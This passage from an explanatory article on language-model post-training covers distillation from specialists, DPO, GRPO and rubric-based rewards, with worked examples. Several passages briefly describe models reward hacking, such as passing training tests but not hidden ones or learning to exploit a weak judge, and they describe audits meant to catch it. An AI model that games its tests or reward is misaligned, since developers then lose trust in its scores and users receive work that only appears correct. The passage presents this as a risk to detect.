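DeepSeek then uses on-policy distillation to combine more than ten specialists into the final model. The final model generates answers, and training reduces a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the specialists. DeepSeek chose this approach because merging the specialists' weights, or training on all the tasks together, often lowers performance.

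Zhipu compares the policy's and teacher's probabilities only for the token the policy wrote, while DeepSeek compares them for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the policy gives two possible tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. With Zhipu's formula, the advantage is +0.59 if the policy writes the first token and −1.61 if it writes the second. DeepSeek's method uses both probabilities every time, so the update doesn't depend on which token the policy wrote. This makes the signal steadier but requires more data from the teachers. To save memory, DeepSeek stores each teacher's last internal state and computes the full set of probabilities from it when needed.

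Other developers have adopted similar designs. Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes five specialist models, for software engineering, web coding, command-line work, web search and general tasks. Each was trained with imitation and reinforcement learning, and the five were then combined through on-policy distillation. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on general, agent and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary, describes nine teacher models, one for each combination of three areas and three levels of effort.

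Imitation sometimes comes after reinforcement learning. For three sizes of the open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers merged models trained with reinforcement learning and then trained the result by imitation. Much of the imitation data was not checked for a correct final answer, but every recorded session had to pass checks of format and behaviour. The developers argue that even unsuccessful sessions can teach useful habits, such as planning and exploring a codebase. They repeated the successful sessions in the last phase of training.

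### Which signals developers use, and what happened to DPO

The recipes use similar signals for similar tasks but combine them differently. The table includes Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), an earlier model that graded its own open-ended answers against rubrics.

| Recipe | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Program, with PPO | Pairs from an LLM judge, with DPO | Successive stages |
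| DeepSeek-R1 | Program, with GRPO | Reward models, with GRPO | Both rewards in the last stage |
| *Kimi K2* | Checkable rewards | The model's own rubric grades | Joint reinforcement learning |
| *GLM-5* | Tests and judge models, with GRPO | Rules, reward models and generative judges | Successive stages, then distillation |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules and tests, with GRPO | Generative judge with rubrics, with GRPO | Distillation from specialists |

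Developers score responses with programs or tests where they can, and with learned judges elsewhere. For open-ended tasks, some newer recipes have replaced reward models that output only a number with judges that apply written criteria, though Zhipu still uses both kinds.

Published recipes differ on whether to include DPO. Ai2 kept it between the imitation and reinforcement learning stages in its Olmo 3 models of late 2025, whereas Zhipu and DeepSeek describe no DPO stage for their 2026 models and don't explain its absence. One plausible reason is that a developer already running GRPO with a judge can use the same system to train on preferences, so a separate DPO stage saves little work. This wouldn't apply to a team without such a system. The RLHF Book reports that reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model, took four weeks on 200 GPUs.

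These recipes come from developers that release their models' weights. Closed developers disclose much less. OpenAI published InstructGPT's stages, data and settings in 2022. In its GPT-4 report a year later, it confirmed that it had used RLHF but didn't describe the training method in detail, citing competition and safety. Anthropic has published research on Constitutional AI and names human feedback among its methods. Closed developers' publications generally leave out the order of the stages, the mix of rewards and the exact update rule, so outsiders can't tell whether the leading closed models still use DPO.

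### Three worked choices

A small team with 20,000 logged comparisons of support replies should start with offline DPO, using LoRA to save memory. The team already has the pairs, and offline DPO doesn't require running a judge or generating answers during training. If another model or human staff wrote the logged replies, the team should first train its model to imitate the chosen ones, then use the result as the reference model.

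To check the labels first, two experienced members of staff could independently relabel 300 random pairs without seeing the recorded choices, then settle their disagreements. If their final labels contradict the log on 20% of pairs, about a fifth of the log is probably wrong. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' simplified assumptions, 20,000 pairs with random errors at that rate are about as useful as 7,200 clean ones, which may still be enough. Consistent errors are more serious. If the staff often find that the logged choice is the longer but less accurate answer, the team should correct those pairs before training.

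The team should then have staff compare replies from several checkpoints with those of the imitation-trained model, without knowing which model wrote which. A checkpoint that was only as good as the imitation-trained model would be unlikely to win 60% of 200 comparisons. The team should change method if the model starts making a new kind of mistake that the logged pairs don't cover, such as promising refunds the company doesn't offer, because more passes over the same log won't fix it. The team could switch to online DPO, with an LLM judge that has the company's refund rules in its prompt.

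GRPO is the natural choice for a coding model with good tests, because the tests can score every new program and the model can learn from its own attempts. A short imitation stage beforehand can teach the model the expected format and how to use its tools.

Before training, the developer should check the tests by sampling programs from the starting model, running the passing ones on a hidden set of tests and having programmers read 100 of them. If all 100 are correct, probably fewer than 3% of passing programs are wrong. The starting model may not yet use the tricks that training would reward, so the developer should repeat this check during training. The developers of *K2-Horizon* also audited passing coding runs for reward hacking.

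If the pass rate rises on the training tests but not on the hidden ones, the developer should stop training and repair the tests. The developer should change method if every attempt fails in nearly every group, because GRPO then has nothing to reinforce. The model needs easier tasks or successful solutions to imitate.

*K2-Horizon* describes one way to obtain such solutions. When a model failed a task, an advisor with access to the reference solution and hidden tests added hints to the model's reasoning without revealing the answer. This raised the share of tasks with at least one successful run from 54% to 73%. Once the policy can solve some of the tasks itself, the developer can return to GRPO.

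GRPO with rubric rewards suits a medical assistant whose developer has expert time for a few hundred rubrics, but the experts shouldn't spend all that time writing rubrics for training. Clinicians in an earlier project needed 17.7 minutes per rubric, and at that rate 300 rubrics would take about 89 hours. Gunjal and colleagues trained on thousands of prompts, and rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as physicians' rubrics. The developer could therefore have a model write the training rubrics, use 100 expert rubrics to find and correct their faults, and keep the other 200 for testing.

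When the starting model rarely gives a fully acceptable answer, a rubric has an advantage over a single pass or fail because it can distinguish an answer that meets five criteria from one that meets two, even if every answer in the group would fail. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested this by comparing graded rewards with pass-or-fail ones under GRPO, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The graded runs also replaced groups whose answers all had the same score, while the pass-or-fail run did not, so any difference in results can't be attributed to the type of reward alone.

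Each rubric criterion should cover one point, because judges often give full credit when an answer meets only part of a longer criterion. Rubrics should also include criteria for dangerous advice, false claims and irrelevant detail. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives such criteria negative weights on HealthBench, so an answer loses points for each one it meets.

Before training, physicians should check the judge on the model's own answers. Suppose they review 1,000 of its decisions on individual criteria. The judge marked 500 as met, and the physicians agree with 450 of those, so its precision is 90%. If the physicians think 600 were met in total, the judge found 450 of the 600, so its recall is 75%. Low precision is more dangerous than low recall, because the model is then rewarded for things its answers don't contain.

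The check has to use the judge exactly as training will. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* measured precision and recall with the same set-up it used in training, with three criteria in each call and little reasoning, though checking one criterion at a time might have been more accurate. The paper argues that training is robust to wrong rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because a weak judge gave wrong credit more often as their policy learned to exploit it.

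During training, physicians should also compare the new answers with those of the starting model, without seeing the rubrics, and count false or unsafe statements. If the rubric score rises while physicians increasingly prefer the old answers, the developer should stop training and revise the rubrics. If the same thing happens after the revision, the criteria are probably missing something the physicians can recognise but not easily write down. The physicians' remaining time would then be better spent comparing pairs of the model's answers for DPO.
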